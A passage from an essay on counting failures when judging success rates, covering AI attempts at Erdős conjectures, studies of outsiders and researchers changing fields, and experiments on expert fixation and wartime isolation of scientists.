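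This design removes reporting bias because the list of problems is set before anyone knows which will be solved. Readers can see all 68 conjectures, so a researcher can't leave out 66 failures or decide afterwards that the unsolved problems were badly posed or not worth counting. The number of attempts, the budget and the test of success also have to be fixed in advance, or a researcher could keep trying until something worked and report only the final score.

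GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI supplied before its release, resolved two of the 68, proving one conjecture and disproving another. The other four models, two earlier GPT models and two versions of Claude Fable, resolved none. The researchers' software had calculated Astra's costs at a cheaper model's prices, so each attempt had roughly twice the intended budget. In that run, Astra also disproved Erdős's problem 1, which he had posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. The disproof cost $405 at the correct prices, which was over the intended budget, so the researchers followed their own rules and left it out of the score.

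A success rate on a fixed list applies only to the problems on it, and Bloom deliberately chose hard ones, seven of them about the same type of set. The 3% may also understate what Astra could do in ordinary mathematical language, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Another test, First Proof, uses research problems whose contributors have solved them but not published the answers. On seven of the ten problems in its second round, in mid-2026, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade. Those problems had short proofs, whereas some of Bloom's may have no proof that anyone could find with present methods.

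The success rate in published papers is much higher. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) collected mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 that credited AI with a substantive contribution. These papers discussed 717 named open problems and described 71% of them as fully resolved. If the true success rate in that period was 2–3%, the correction for missing failures implies that a success was roughly a hundred times as likely as a failure to appear in a paper. This comparison is rough because the papers include joint work by experts and AI on carefully chosen problems.

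Some people now publish failures routinely. Left to Solve, a public site with more than 57,000 open problems, invites people to have their AI agents work on them. Its "graveyard" records every attempt that an agent hands back, with the reason, but not attempts that people abandon without handing back.

### Rates per attempt, per problem and per dollar

After the controlled run, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra more attempts at the same conjectures, often with bigger budgets. They reported these separately because the number of attempts and the settings varied. Astra resolved five conjectures at least once.

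| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Of the other 63 conjectures, Astra attempted 56 between two and five times each, for a total of 172 completed attempts, and resolved none.

In the controlled run, the rate per attempt and the rate per problem were the same because each conjecture got one attempt. With repeated attempts, they measure different things. The rate per problem is the share of conjectures that Astra resolved at least once, which is 5 of 68, or 7.4%. It can only rise as attempts continue, so it means little without the number of attempts. The rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeeded, which was 14 of the 192 on these 61 conjectures, or 7.3%.

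The two figures nearly match by coincidence, and the 7.3% is a poor guide to any one conjecture. Astra succeeded on every try for two conjectures, on some tries for three, and on none for 56. A failure suggests that the conjecture is one of the many Astra can't solve, so the expected chance of success on the next try is below 7%. If every try had an independent 7% chance, at least one of ten tries at a problem would succeed about half the time. Given the 172 failures, that estimate is far too optimistic for most of Bloom's list.

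A rate per dollar has to include the money spent on failures, which can exceed the cost of the successes. An attempt stops when it succeeds, but a failing attempt usually continues until the budget runs out. In the controlled run, the two successes cost $218 and $247, while the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per resolved conjecture. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five resolved conjectures. Some of the extra money went to solving the same conjectures again, which helped measure reliability but produced no new answers.

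Together, the cheapest successful attempts on each of the five conjectures cost less than $1,600. A company could truthfully announce that its model had settled five of Erdős's hardest problems for that amount, and readers would underestimate the cost by a factor of almost 140. OpenAI gave a figure of this kind in August, estimating that the computation needed to find its ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). If the rumoured 500 attempts had each cost as much as the average success, the total would have been $100,000, or $10,000 per solution.

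The relevant success rate depends on the decision. A person with one problem and one AI subscription needs the rate per attempt on similar problems. A funder who wants as many solutions as possible needs the number of solutions per dollar, and should probably move to a new problem after a few failures. To judge whether a problem was as hard as its reputation suggested, it helps to know how many models and people had already tried it.

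### How quickly the rates have risen

These figures do not show the limit of what AI can do. The four older models in the controlled run scored zero, and Astra's two successes came from a model that was new at the time, with stronger models following within weeks.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers that an internal model had written on 372 problems from across mathematics. According to Liu, OpenAI this time disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which makes the success rate 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. On that basis, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. About 4% of the attempts led to results with complete proofs in Lean. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen.

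Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt used as much computation as a successful one, each published result cost about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000.

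The October problems were not the ones on Bloom's list, so the rise from 3% to 9% may partly reflect easier problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 groups of papers. Two of them allow a more direct comparison, because they address questions that were on the list of 68 and that Astra had failed on in the controlled run. One is on Erdős's conjecture that any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains evenly spaced sequences of every length. The other shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. Xie also names "rediscovery without citation" as a recurring pattern in the papers, so that problem persists in the newer models' work.

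By December, AI was helping to solve famous problems too. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, and that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. That count leaves out failed attempts, so it shows how quickly solutions are arriving but not how often any one model, or a person with a subscription to one, succeeds.

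## How outsiders perform when failures are counted

Nobody has tested human outsiders and insiders on a fixed list of hard problems, as Adamczewski and Bloom did with AI models. But several studies use records that include some failures, such as losing entries in research contests and papers that hardly anyone cited. In most of these records, people who stay close to their own field are more successful, though outsiders did better in the study that their supporters cite most often.

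### The InnoCentive contests

In 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly launched InnoCentive, a website where firms offered cash prizes for solutions to research problems. The firms' own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of the problems, in some cases over several years. Anyone could enter, entrants did not know who else was competing, and the firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 of these problems, from 26 firms.

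| Stage | People | Share who won a prize |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on the site | Up to 80,000 | 0.07% |
| Opened at least one full problem | 14,659 | 0.4% |
| Submitted a solution | 993 | 5.9% |
| Won | 59 | |

The firms gave prizes for 49 of the 166 problems, or 29.5%.

These totals do not separate outsiders from insiders, so Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 entrants and received 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated a problem they had worked on from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). The average rating was 2.9, so a typical entrant worked in or near their own field.

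People who rated the problem as further from their field won more often. Jeppesen and Lakhani allowed for the hours people had spent, their familiarity with the problem, their range of interests, their gender and the factors that led them to enter at all. They report that each extra point of distance then raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Taken literally, this is a small effect. Someone with a 12% chance on a problem inside their field, which was the average chance among those who answered, would have a chance of about 14% on one well outside it. (The type of statistical model they used normally gives changes in percentage points. If that is what the figure means, the effect was much larger.)

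The effect is uncertain on either reading, because its standard error was about half its size. Before any adjustment, the correlation between distance and winning was 0.088, so distance accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who won. When Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded the 36 people who had worked in teams, the probability of getting such a strong result if distance made no difference rose from 5% to 11%, partly because the sample was smaller.

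Uneven response rates to the survey may have distorted the comparison. About two thirds of the winners answered it, but only 30% of the other entrants did. Jeppesen and Lakhani checked whether winners from other fields were especially likely to answer and found no sign that they were. But non-respondents had not rated their distance from the problem's field, so the check relied on whether a person's declared interests matched the problem's discipline.

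The study also counted women as outsiders, whatever their training, because earlier research had shown that women were often shut out of the inner circles of science. Among survey respondents, 7 of 32 women had won (22%), compared with 32 of 288 men (11%), and the statistical model also showed a clear advantage for women. Among all 993 entrants, whose gender was on record, the gap was smaller, with 9 of 113 women (8.0%) and 50 of 880 men (5.7%) winning. With only nine women among the winners, chance could easily account for that difference.

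Few of the entrants were amateurs. Of those who answered, 65% had a PhD and another 19% had some other advanced degree. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, and the others spent 33. Among the winners, 72.5% based their solution at least partly on earlier ones, either their own or other people's, and 27.5% started from scratch. The losers gave much the same answers, so starting from scratch did not distinguish the winners.

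One firm could not tell whether a change it had seen during a research programme was a sign of poisoning, even after consulting specialists. A scientist with a PhD in protein crystallography, the study of the shapes of proteins, solved the problem with methods common in her field. Another problem, how to deliver a food-grade polymer, had four winners: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist. Each used an approach that was common in their own work but new to the firm. Like John Hopfield, these winners brought expertise from another field.

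### The pivot penalty

A much larger study measures distance by what researchers cite, so it does not rely on their opinion of themselves. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (*Nature*, 2025), analysed 37 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2020 and 1.8 million US patents from 1980 to 2015. They use the word "pivot" for a researcher's move away from the subjects of their own earlier work, and they measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. For each new paper, they count its references to each journal and compare them with the author's references over the previous three years:

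pivot = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a is the list of earlier counts and b is the list of new ones. Multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding up the results gives a · b. The length of a list, |a| or |b|, is the square root of the sum of its squared counts.

Suppose a biologist's recent papers cited journal A eight times and journal B six times, and her new paper cites B three times and C four times. Only B appears in both lists, so a · b is 6 × 3 = 18. The vectors have lengths 10 and 5, so the pivot is 1 − 18 ÷ 50 = 0.64. The pivot would be 0 if the new paper had cited A and B in the old proportions, and 1 if it had cited neither. In practice, papers within an author's usual broad field average about 0.5, and an author's first paper in a new field averages about 0.7. For patents, the researchers use technology classes in place of journals.

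A "hit" is a paper or patent among the most cited 5% in its field and year, so the average hit rate is 5%.

| | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, papers | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Hit rate, patents | 8.0% | 3.8% |
| Average citations to papers, compared with the field's average | 30% above | 55% below |

Hill and colleagues found the same downward slope in 143 of 153 scientific fields. The ten exceptions contain only 0.18% of all papers and include visual arts and some small branches of computing, where people publish in books or conference proceedings, so journal papers don't represent the subject well. The slope has become steeper over time in 88% of fields. Hill and colleagues also calculate that moving to a new broad field is associated with a drop of about 40% in the chance of writing a hit paper.

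Denrell's work on risky strategies raises the possibility that an approach with poor average results can still produce most of the spectacular successes, so averages alone would not show whether pivoting is that kind of gamble. If it were, large pivots would be common among both the most cited and the least cited papers. Hill and colleagues did not find this pattern when they compared the tenth of papers with the largest pivots to the tenth with the smallest. In the least cited tenth of all papers, large pivots were almost twice as common as small ones. In the most cited tenth, small pivots were almost three times as common as large ones, and in the top 0.1% they were about seven times as common.

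This is the best evidence against the idea that outsiders do better at the very top, but the top 0.1% of 34 million papers is about 34,000 papers, far more than the number of discoveries that become famous. The few dozen greatest discoveries could follow a different pattern without noticeably changing these figures.

The mixture of ideas in the papers may be part of the explanation. Earlier research on citations had found that high-impact papers usually cite combinations of journals that often appear together, along with a few rare combinations. Papers with large pivots contain plenty of rare combinations but few common ones. However, a substantial penalty remained after Hill and colleagues allowed for both kinds of combination.

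Researchers might change subject because their work is already going badly, so a correlation between pivots and low impact does not prove that pivoting lowers impact. To test whether it does, Hill and colleagues studied retractions. When a journal withdraws a paper, researchers who were building on it have a reason to change direction, whatever the state of their careers.

The researchers started from 13,455 retracted papers and found 164,988 authors who had cited one before its retraction, excluding those who wrote it. They compared these people with 162,793 similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journals and years. After the retractions, the first group pivoted more than the second, and their hit rate fell relative to the second group's. The team got similar results when they counted only citations from a paper's first two years.

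The test supports a causal effect, though it isn't conclusive. A retraction can also make people lose a result they were relying on and perhaps months of work, which could lower the impact of their later papers even if they stayed on the same subject. People who leave a subject because of a retraction may also do worse than people who leave because they have a good idea about another one.

The COVID-19 pandemic was closer to the second situation, since it drew researchers from many fields to an urgent new problem. Hill and colleagues found a penalty among COVID papers from 2020 too, but the slope was negative in only about 60% of the fields they could test, compared with about 90% for other papers that year. Some of this difference may be noise, because the COVID samples were smaller. Newcomers may also be at less of a disadvantage when a problem is so new that it has few insiders.

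### Objections to the pivot penalty

One objection is that citations measure attention, which unfamiliar work may take longer to attract. Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report an independent evaluator's concerns about the study, including the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and the use of journals rather than fields to measure distance. The evaluator also thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough.

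The *Nature* version addresses several of these points. The penalty was similar when the researchers counted citations over two, five or ten years, and it remained when they used 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals. Ten years may still be too short for an idea like Wegener's continental drift, which most geologists rejected for decades.

Some of the checks do not use citations between papers. For about 802,000 patents owned by publicly traded companies, the researchers used an estimate of each patent's value based on how the company's share price moved on the day the patent was issued. Patents with larger pivots were worth substantially less. Papers with large pivots were also less likely to be cited in later patents, which suggests they were less useful outside science too.

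Reputation is harder to rule out. When a researcher pivots, people in the new field may ignore good work by someone they don't know. *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion piece in Undark, takes the result as evidence of a bias in modern science against researchers who explore beyond their established field. Its writer had worked on a study of how the pandemic changed the population of American prisons, and a colleague responded, "I don't even know what this has to do with your area of expertise".

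Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, so differences in talent or general fame cannot explain the penalty. The penalty persisted when they compared papers that one author had published in the same year and field, or even in the same journal. These comparisons can't fully remove the effect of being unknown to a particular subject's readers. The share-price results are more persuasive on this point, because investors have little reason to care about an inventor's standing among academics. Even so, bias against unfamiliar authors probably accounts for some of the penalty.

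The most important objection about survivorship bias is that the study covers only published papers and granted patents. To address this, the researchers examined 1.07 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. Nearly all the preprints with the smallest pivots appeared in a journal within five years, compared with about two thirds of those with the largest. Counting the unpublished preprints as misses lowers the hit rate for large pivots from 2.2% to about 1.5%, while the rate for small pivots stays near 7.4%. (The study's supplement puts the fall at about two thirds, but its formula gives one third.) With more of the failures counted, the hit rate for small pivots is about five times the rate for large pivots, rather than about three times.

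Projects that people abandoned before writing anything are still missing from the data. Researchers probably abandon more projects in unfamiliar fields than in their own, and if so, the true penalty for outsiders is even larger.

The study provides less evidence about complete outsiders. It includes only people with at least five publications, and only papers that cite at least five earlier works. It therefore compares trained researchers who stay close to their subject with those who move away from it. It does not cover Liam Price with his chatbot or the people who wrote to Göttingen, or measure how much prior work researchers had read before they changed direction.

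### Newcomers after a star scientist's death

Some newcomers do very well. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared the 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had been working with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

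After a star's death, the number of papers by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. Among the non-collaborators' papers, those in the most cited 1% rose by about 38%, those in the next 4% rose by about 26%, and those in the least cited quarter did not rise. On these figures, the additional papers were roughly four times as likely to reach the top 1% as the papers non-collaborators were already publishing.

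To find out who wrote the additional papers, Azoulay and colleagues calculated how much of each author's earlier work had been in the star's subfield. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or nothing there before, not from the star's existing rivals. These newcomers mostly worked on the subfield's central topics, but they drew on literature from outside it and were more likely to cite recent work.

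Their success does not show that newcomers have a high success rate, because the study counts papers and so omits scientists who moved into a subfield and published nothing. The number of people who considered entering but decided against it is also unknown, and those who entered may have had the best ideas. Azoulay and colleagues could identify only scientists who worked at US medical schools or held grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. They describe the newcomers as "not necessarily novice scientists".

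The study suggests why a subject might still have good opportunities for outsiders. The stars rarely controlled money or journals directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away out of reluctance to challenge a leading figure, since the growth occurred mainly in subfields that had lost an especially eminent star. The growth was also weaker where the star's collaborators held influential positions. Good problems had probably been available for years, and few people outside the star's circle had tried them.

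### Inventors and company founders

Stories of breakthroughs often confuse how different an invention is from all earlier inventions with how unfamiliar its subject was to the inventor. Patents make it possible to separate the two. In *Paradise of Novelty—or Loss of Human Capital?* (2018), Sam Arts and Lee Fleming found that when inventors moved into a field that was new to them, their patents became more novel but less valuable on average.

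Kneeland, Schilling and Aharonson (2020), in *Exploring Uncharted Territory*, studied the first kind. Among about 1.5 million US patents from the 1990s, they identified the 8% that were at least two steps away from any existing patent in their combination of technologies. These outliers later received more citations than other patents, 20.8 on average against 17.0. Their inventors were less experienced, with 17 patents per team in the previous ten years against 22. Outliers were also somewhat more common among independent inventors, who owned their patents themselves, making up 9.9% of their patents compared with 7.5% of all others.

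The outlier patents also cited more prior work than the others did, so these results support outsiders less than they seem to. Each doubling of the number of earlier patents cited went with a 20% increase in a patent's odds of being an outlier, and each doubling of the number of scientific articles cited went with a 5% increase. Inventors or their lawyers can add references after the idea has come, so the citations don't prove that the inventors had read all of the cited work beforehand. But they make it unlikely that most of these unusual inventions came from people who knew nothing of their field.

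Kneeland and colleagues interviewed inventors of nine of the most distant patents. One was Lanny Liebeskind, a chemistry professor who had found a way to make an antimicrobial coating stable in water. He said he had approached the problem from basic chemistry "without worrying about what was already known". This first-principles approach worked, but he had spent a career learning those principles. The sample also contains only granted patents, so it leaves out similar attempts that failed.

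These stories also often feature inventors who work alone. Kneeland and colleagues summarise a 2010 study in which Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming compared lone inventors with teams. Teams produced more of the extremely successful patents and fewer of the very poor ones, apparently because team members weed out bad ideas without losing the good ones. Lone inventors are not necessarily outsiders, since they may have decades of experience in the field. But as with large pivots, the group with more failures did not make up for them with more great successes.

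In business, the best data are on company founders. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), by Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda, used US government records of about 2.7 million people who had founded companies that hired at least one employee. The records include companies that closed or stayed small, so they do not have the gap Denrell criticized. The founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand companies were 45 on average when they started. Founders who had worked for at least three years in the same narrow industry were 85% more likely to build a highly successful company than founders with no experience in it.

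People with industry experience may also have had more savings and better contacts, so knowledge may not explain all of the 85%. The records also leave out anyone who gave up before hiring an employee.

### Why the findings differ

Researchers have long disagreed about who counts as an outsider. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn and the historian Richard Hirsh studied scientists in X-ray astronomy and doubted the common claim that innovations come mainly from people on the margins of a field. The following year Roger Handberg and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published replies, Simonton's titled "Is the marginal effect all that marginal?", and Gieryn and Hirsh answered them. Jeppesen and Lakhani describe the dispute as being about both how to measure marginality and how much it matters.

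The newer studies still differ in whom they call outsiders, and in which failures they leave out.

| Study | Who counts as an outsider | Failures on record | Failures still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeppesen and Lakhani | People who rate a problem as outside their own field | Losing entries | Attempts that people never submitted |
| Hill and colleagues | Researchers who cite different journals from before | Papers and patents with few citations, unpublished preprints | Projects that nobody wrote up |
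| Azoulay and colleagues | Scientists with little earlier work in a subfield | Papers with few citations | Newcomers who published nothing |
| Kneeland and colleagues | Teams with few earlier patents | Patents with few citations | Rejected applications and abandoned ideas |
| Azoulay, Jones, Kim and Miranda | Founders with no experience in their industry | Companies that closed or stayed small | Plans that people dropped before hiring anyone |

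Even with a single definition, both kinds of finding could be true, because the studies cover different problems. InnoCentive's clients mostly posted problems that their own scientists had failed to solve. Suppose a firm has 100 problems, its specialists can solve 80 of them, and an expert from another field has a 10% chance of solving any given one. A study of all 100 would find a heavy penalty for working outside one's field, since the specialists are eight times as likely to succeed. But the firm posts only the 20 problems its specialists could not solve, and the outsider can solve about two of these, so a study of the posted problems would find that outsiders did better.

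The example is exaggerated, because other specialists could still have solved some of the posted problems. But the same reasoning applies to the subfields that had lost a star. Newcomers do best where insiders have already tried their usual methods, or where something other than difficulty has kept people away. Insiders have the advantage when they are still making steady progress, as is the case in most of the 37 million papers.

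Outsiders' results also depend on who chooses to try. Of the 14,659 people who opened an InnoCentive problem, 93% never submitted anything. Those who did presumably thought they knew something useful, and Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against extending their result to people very far from the problem. They suspect that success rises with distance up to a point and then falls, and that their data cover only the rising part because people too far away did not enter. Researchers who publish in a new field have also chosen to do so, though sometimes because a grant, an employer or a retraction pushed them there.

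Whether the odds look good depends on whether one needs a solution or might attempt one. On InnoCentive, firms gave prizes to 75 of roughly 1,640 submissions, or 4.6%, but found solutions to 29.5% of their problems because each problem attracted about ten submissions on average. Solved problems had received an average of 17, and unsolved ones 7. A firm pays only for what works, so it can gain even if each solver will probably fail. Jeppesen and Lakhani, whose study is the best-known evidence in favour of outsiders, write that the likelihood of any one solver winning is "still extremely low".

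## Whether not knowing prior work helps

Studies of outsiders compare people who differ in several ways at once. A newcomer to a field may lack training, contacts and a reputation as well as knowledge of the prior work. If newcomers do badly, that does not prove that reading would have helped them, and if they do well, their ignorance may not be the reason. Someone deciding whether to read the prior work first needs to know if they would do better without it, given the same training and amount of time.

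The ideal test would give a research problem to many equally able people, have a random half of them read the literature, and compare the results several years later. Nobody seems to have done this. Psychologists have run smaller versions, in which they show only some people a method or an example and compare how well the two groups solve a puzzle. Something similar happened to working scientists in 1914, when the First World War cut many of them off from foreign journals.

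### Fixation on a known method

Fixation is the tendency of a known method or example to block the search for a better one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with an experiment in which people measured out a given amount of water using three jars of known sizes. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, then pouring off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3).

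Luchins gave people five problems that this method solves, then two that it also solves but that have a much shorter solution. To get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, a person can use 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 or just 23 − 3. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, report that over 80% of the participants missed the shorter solution. Only the shorter method worked on the next problem, and 64% failed to solve it. In a comparison group that skipped the five introductory problems, 5% failed.

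A few minutes of practice with a good method had made an easy problem hard. In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith found a milder effect in engineering design. They gave design problems to engineering students and professional designers, and showed some of them a flawed sample solution. One task was to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw, and the sample had a straw. People who had seen a sample produced about as many designs as the others, but their designs shared more of the sample's features, including its flaws.

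In both cases the experimenters supplied the misleading idea. The psychologist Jennifer Wiley tested whether people's existing knowledge can mislead them too. The three experiments in *Expertise as mental set* (1998) used a puzzle in which people see three words and look for a fourth that goes with each. For "plate", "broken" and "shot", the answer is "glass", but a baseball fan may get stuck on "home plate". Wiley included puzzles with a misleading link to baseball, and people who knew more about baseball did worse on them.

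Bilalić and colleagues doubt that such results apply to experts at work, because a person who knows a lot about baseball is not an expert in word puzzles. They make the same objection to an experiment in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the surface of the water in a tilted glass. A more controlled repeat of that experiment found that people with more experience of handling liquids did better. Bilalić and colleagues argue that researchers have to test experts on problems in their own field to learn whether expertise causes fixation.

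### Chess players and the familiar checkmate

Bilalić and colleagues chose chess because players have ratings that measure their skill precisely. They showed 34 strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate. The famous "smothered mate", which good players learn early, took five moves, while a less familiar sequence took three. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win.

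Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this altered position.

| Players | Skill, in standard deviations above average | Found the shorter mate, familiar one available | Found the shorter mate, familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | Not needed |
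| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not in the main test | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not in the main test | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not in the main test | 0% |

All the strong players could find the shorter mate, but many did so only when the familiar one was gone. When the familiar mate was available, they played at the level of players about three standard deviations weaker, whom they would almost never lose to. They had little idea that this was happening. Those who missed the shorter mate looked for an alternative for only eight or nine seconds before answering. Twelve other experts who were shown both solutions guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

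Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded chess players' eye movements to find out how a familiar solution kept them from finding a better one. After finding the smothered mate, the players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in the solution they already had. The team concluded that a first idea directs attention towards information that fits it, so a person can sincerely look for a new solution and still not see one.

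A familiar solution also slows chess players after the position has been altered to rule it out. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that players who went straight to the altered position took 37 seconds to find the shorter mate. Players of similar strength who had already met the familiar solution took 78 seconds, even though they knew the position better.

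These results are the best experimental support for the idea that knowledge can blind an expert, but they give less support to the idea that ignorance helps. The grandmasters, who knew the most chess, all found the shorter mate. The researchers also showed the original position to some players below candidate master, and none of them found it. Most class B and class C players could not find it even in the altered position. The players who did better after the change already had enough skill to solve the problem, and the change removed one tempting idea.

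Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye-movement study with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one problem, a familiar-looking move was good but another was better. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move, and their eyes kept returning to that part of the board. The other nine experts gradually looked away from it and found the best move. In three other problems, the familiar-looking move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the club players avoided it and shifted their attention elsewhere.

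The contrast rests on a single problem of the first kind, but it makes sense. People have more reason to try something else when a method fails badly than when it works fairly well. A field is therefore most at risk of fixation when its standard method keeps producing partial results.

### When examples help

Jansson and Smith's experiment led to many others on how examples affect designers. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 studies, and its results were more favourable to examples than Jansson and Smith's. People who had seen examples produced ideas that were more like the examples and fell into fewer categories, but their ideas were also more novel. The more they copied from the examples, the higher the quality of their ideas tended to be.

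The benefit was greater when people saw fewer and less common examples, and greatest when they saw a single uncommon one. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to search one remote area deeply instead of moving between many areas. If the same holds for research, a person gains more from seeing one unusual approach to a problem than from surveying all the usual ones. That is a large extrapolation, because design experiments usually judge ideas sketched in a short session, not finished work.

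Researchers disagree about why examples narrow the range of ideas. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* discusses two explanations. Designers may conform to an example without realising it, or they may leave out solutions the example already contains. In the second case, part of the lost variety does no harm, because the designers already have the missing ideas.

The kind of example probably matters too. Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, point out that examples sometimes stimulate creativity, and propose that only certain types restrict it. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments, describes great variety in their methods and results, even though they took broadly the same approach. A brain-imaging study, *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation* (2022), reports that patterns of brain activity can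 shift when a designer becomes fixated. It recommends that designers consider when to look at existing solutions relative to generating their own.

### Scientists cut off from foreign journals

These were all laboratory experiments. The best evidence on what happens when professional researchers lose access to prior work comes from the First World War. The war divided the leading scientific countries into the Allies and the Central Powers, chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary. Afterwards, Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central Powers until 1926.

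Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the isolation partly from the dates Harvard's librarians stamped on arriving journals. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27.

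Scientists' citations of recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to their citations of research from home. Iaria and colleagues concluded that the scientists mostly did not know about this research, rather than refusing to credit it, because they cited enemy papers from before the war as much as ever.

To estimate the effect on research, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied more on foreign work with fields that had relied on it less. Among the leading papers that American biochemists cited before the war, 32% came from the other camp, mainly from Germany. For American biologists the figure was 6%. If access to prior work matters, the biochemists' output should have fallen relative to the biologists' after 1914. The researchers made this comparison across many fields and countries, for 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. Their data covered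 every scientist in every year from 1905 to 1930, including years without a paper, so those who stopped publishing were still counted.

American biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year in leading journals than they would have if their output had changed in line with the biologists'. The estimated loss was 55% for Italian physicists, who had relied on enemy research more than almost anyone. Losing access to the most cited 1% of research did about twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%.

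Isolated scientists did work more independently, since the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike, but Iaria and colleagues estimated that they also became less likely to make major discoveries. This counts against the argument that isolated scientists might publish fewer routine papers but have more original ideas. For each scientist nominated for a Nobel Prize, Iaria and colleagues identified the most cited paper published before the last nomination. In a field such as American biochemistry, a scientist's chance of publishing such a paper in a given year had been about 1 in 1,000. The estimated fall after 1914 was also about 1 in 1,000, which "effectively wiped out" the chance.

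That phrase is stronger than the data allow. Only 234 of the scientists in the sample received nominations, and the margin of error is so wide that the true loss could be anywhere from about a quarter of the chance of a nomination to all of it. Another measure of originality also suggests a loss, however. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's best research introduced fewer new words, such as "isotope" and "magnetron", in their paper titles, and fewer new words that later appeared in patents.

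Among scientists who depended on foreign research, those with above-average records lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. If knowledge of prior work mainly kept mediocre researchers busy, those with weaker records would have lost more.

The war could also have reduced output by taking away students or turning chemists towards poison gas. The results held when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, allowed for each country's war deaths, and counted only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp. They also found a sharp drop when they compared fields within the United States, where there was no fighting. Before 1914, the fields that relied on foreign research had been improving relative to the others, so the estimates may be too low.

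The study measures the loss of conversation as well as journals, since scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, and seven between 1915 and 1918. The isolated scientists were also trained people who had read the literature up to 1914 and lost access only to later work. Someone who has read nothing on a subject is missing much more, but also has fewer habits to break.

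### AI models with and without a library

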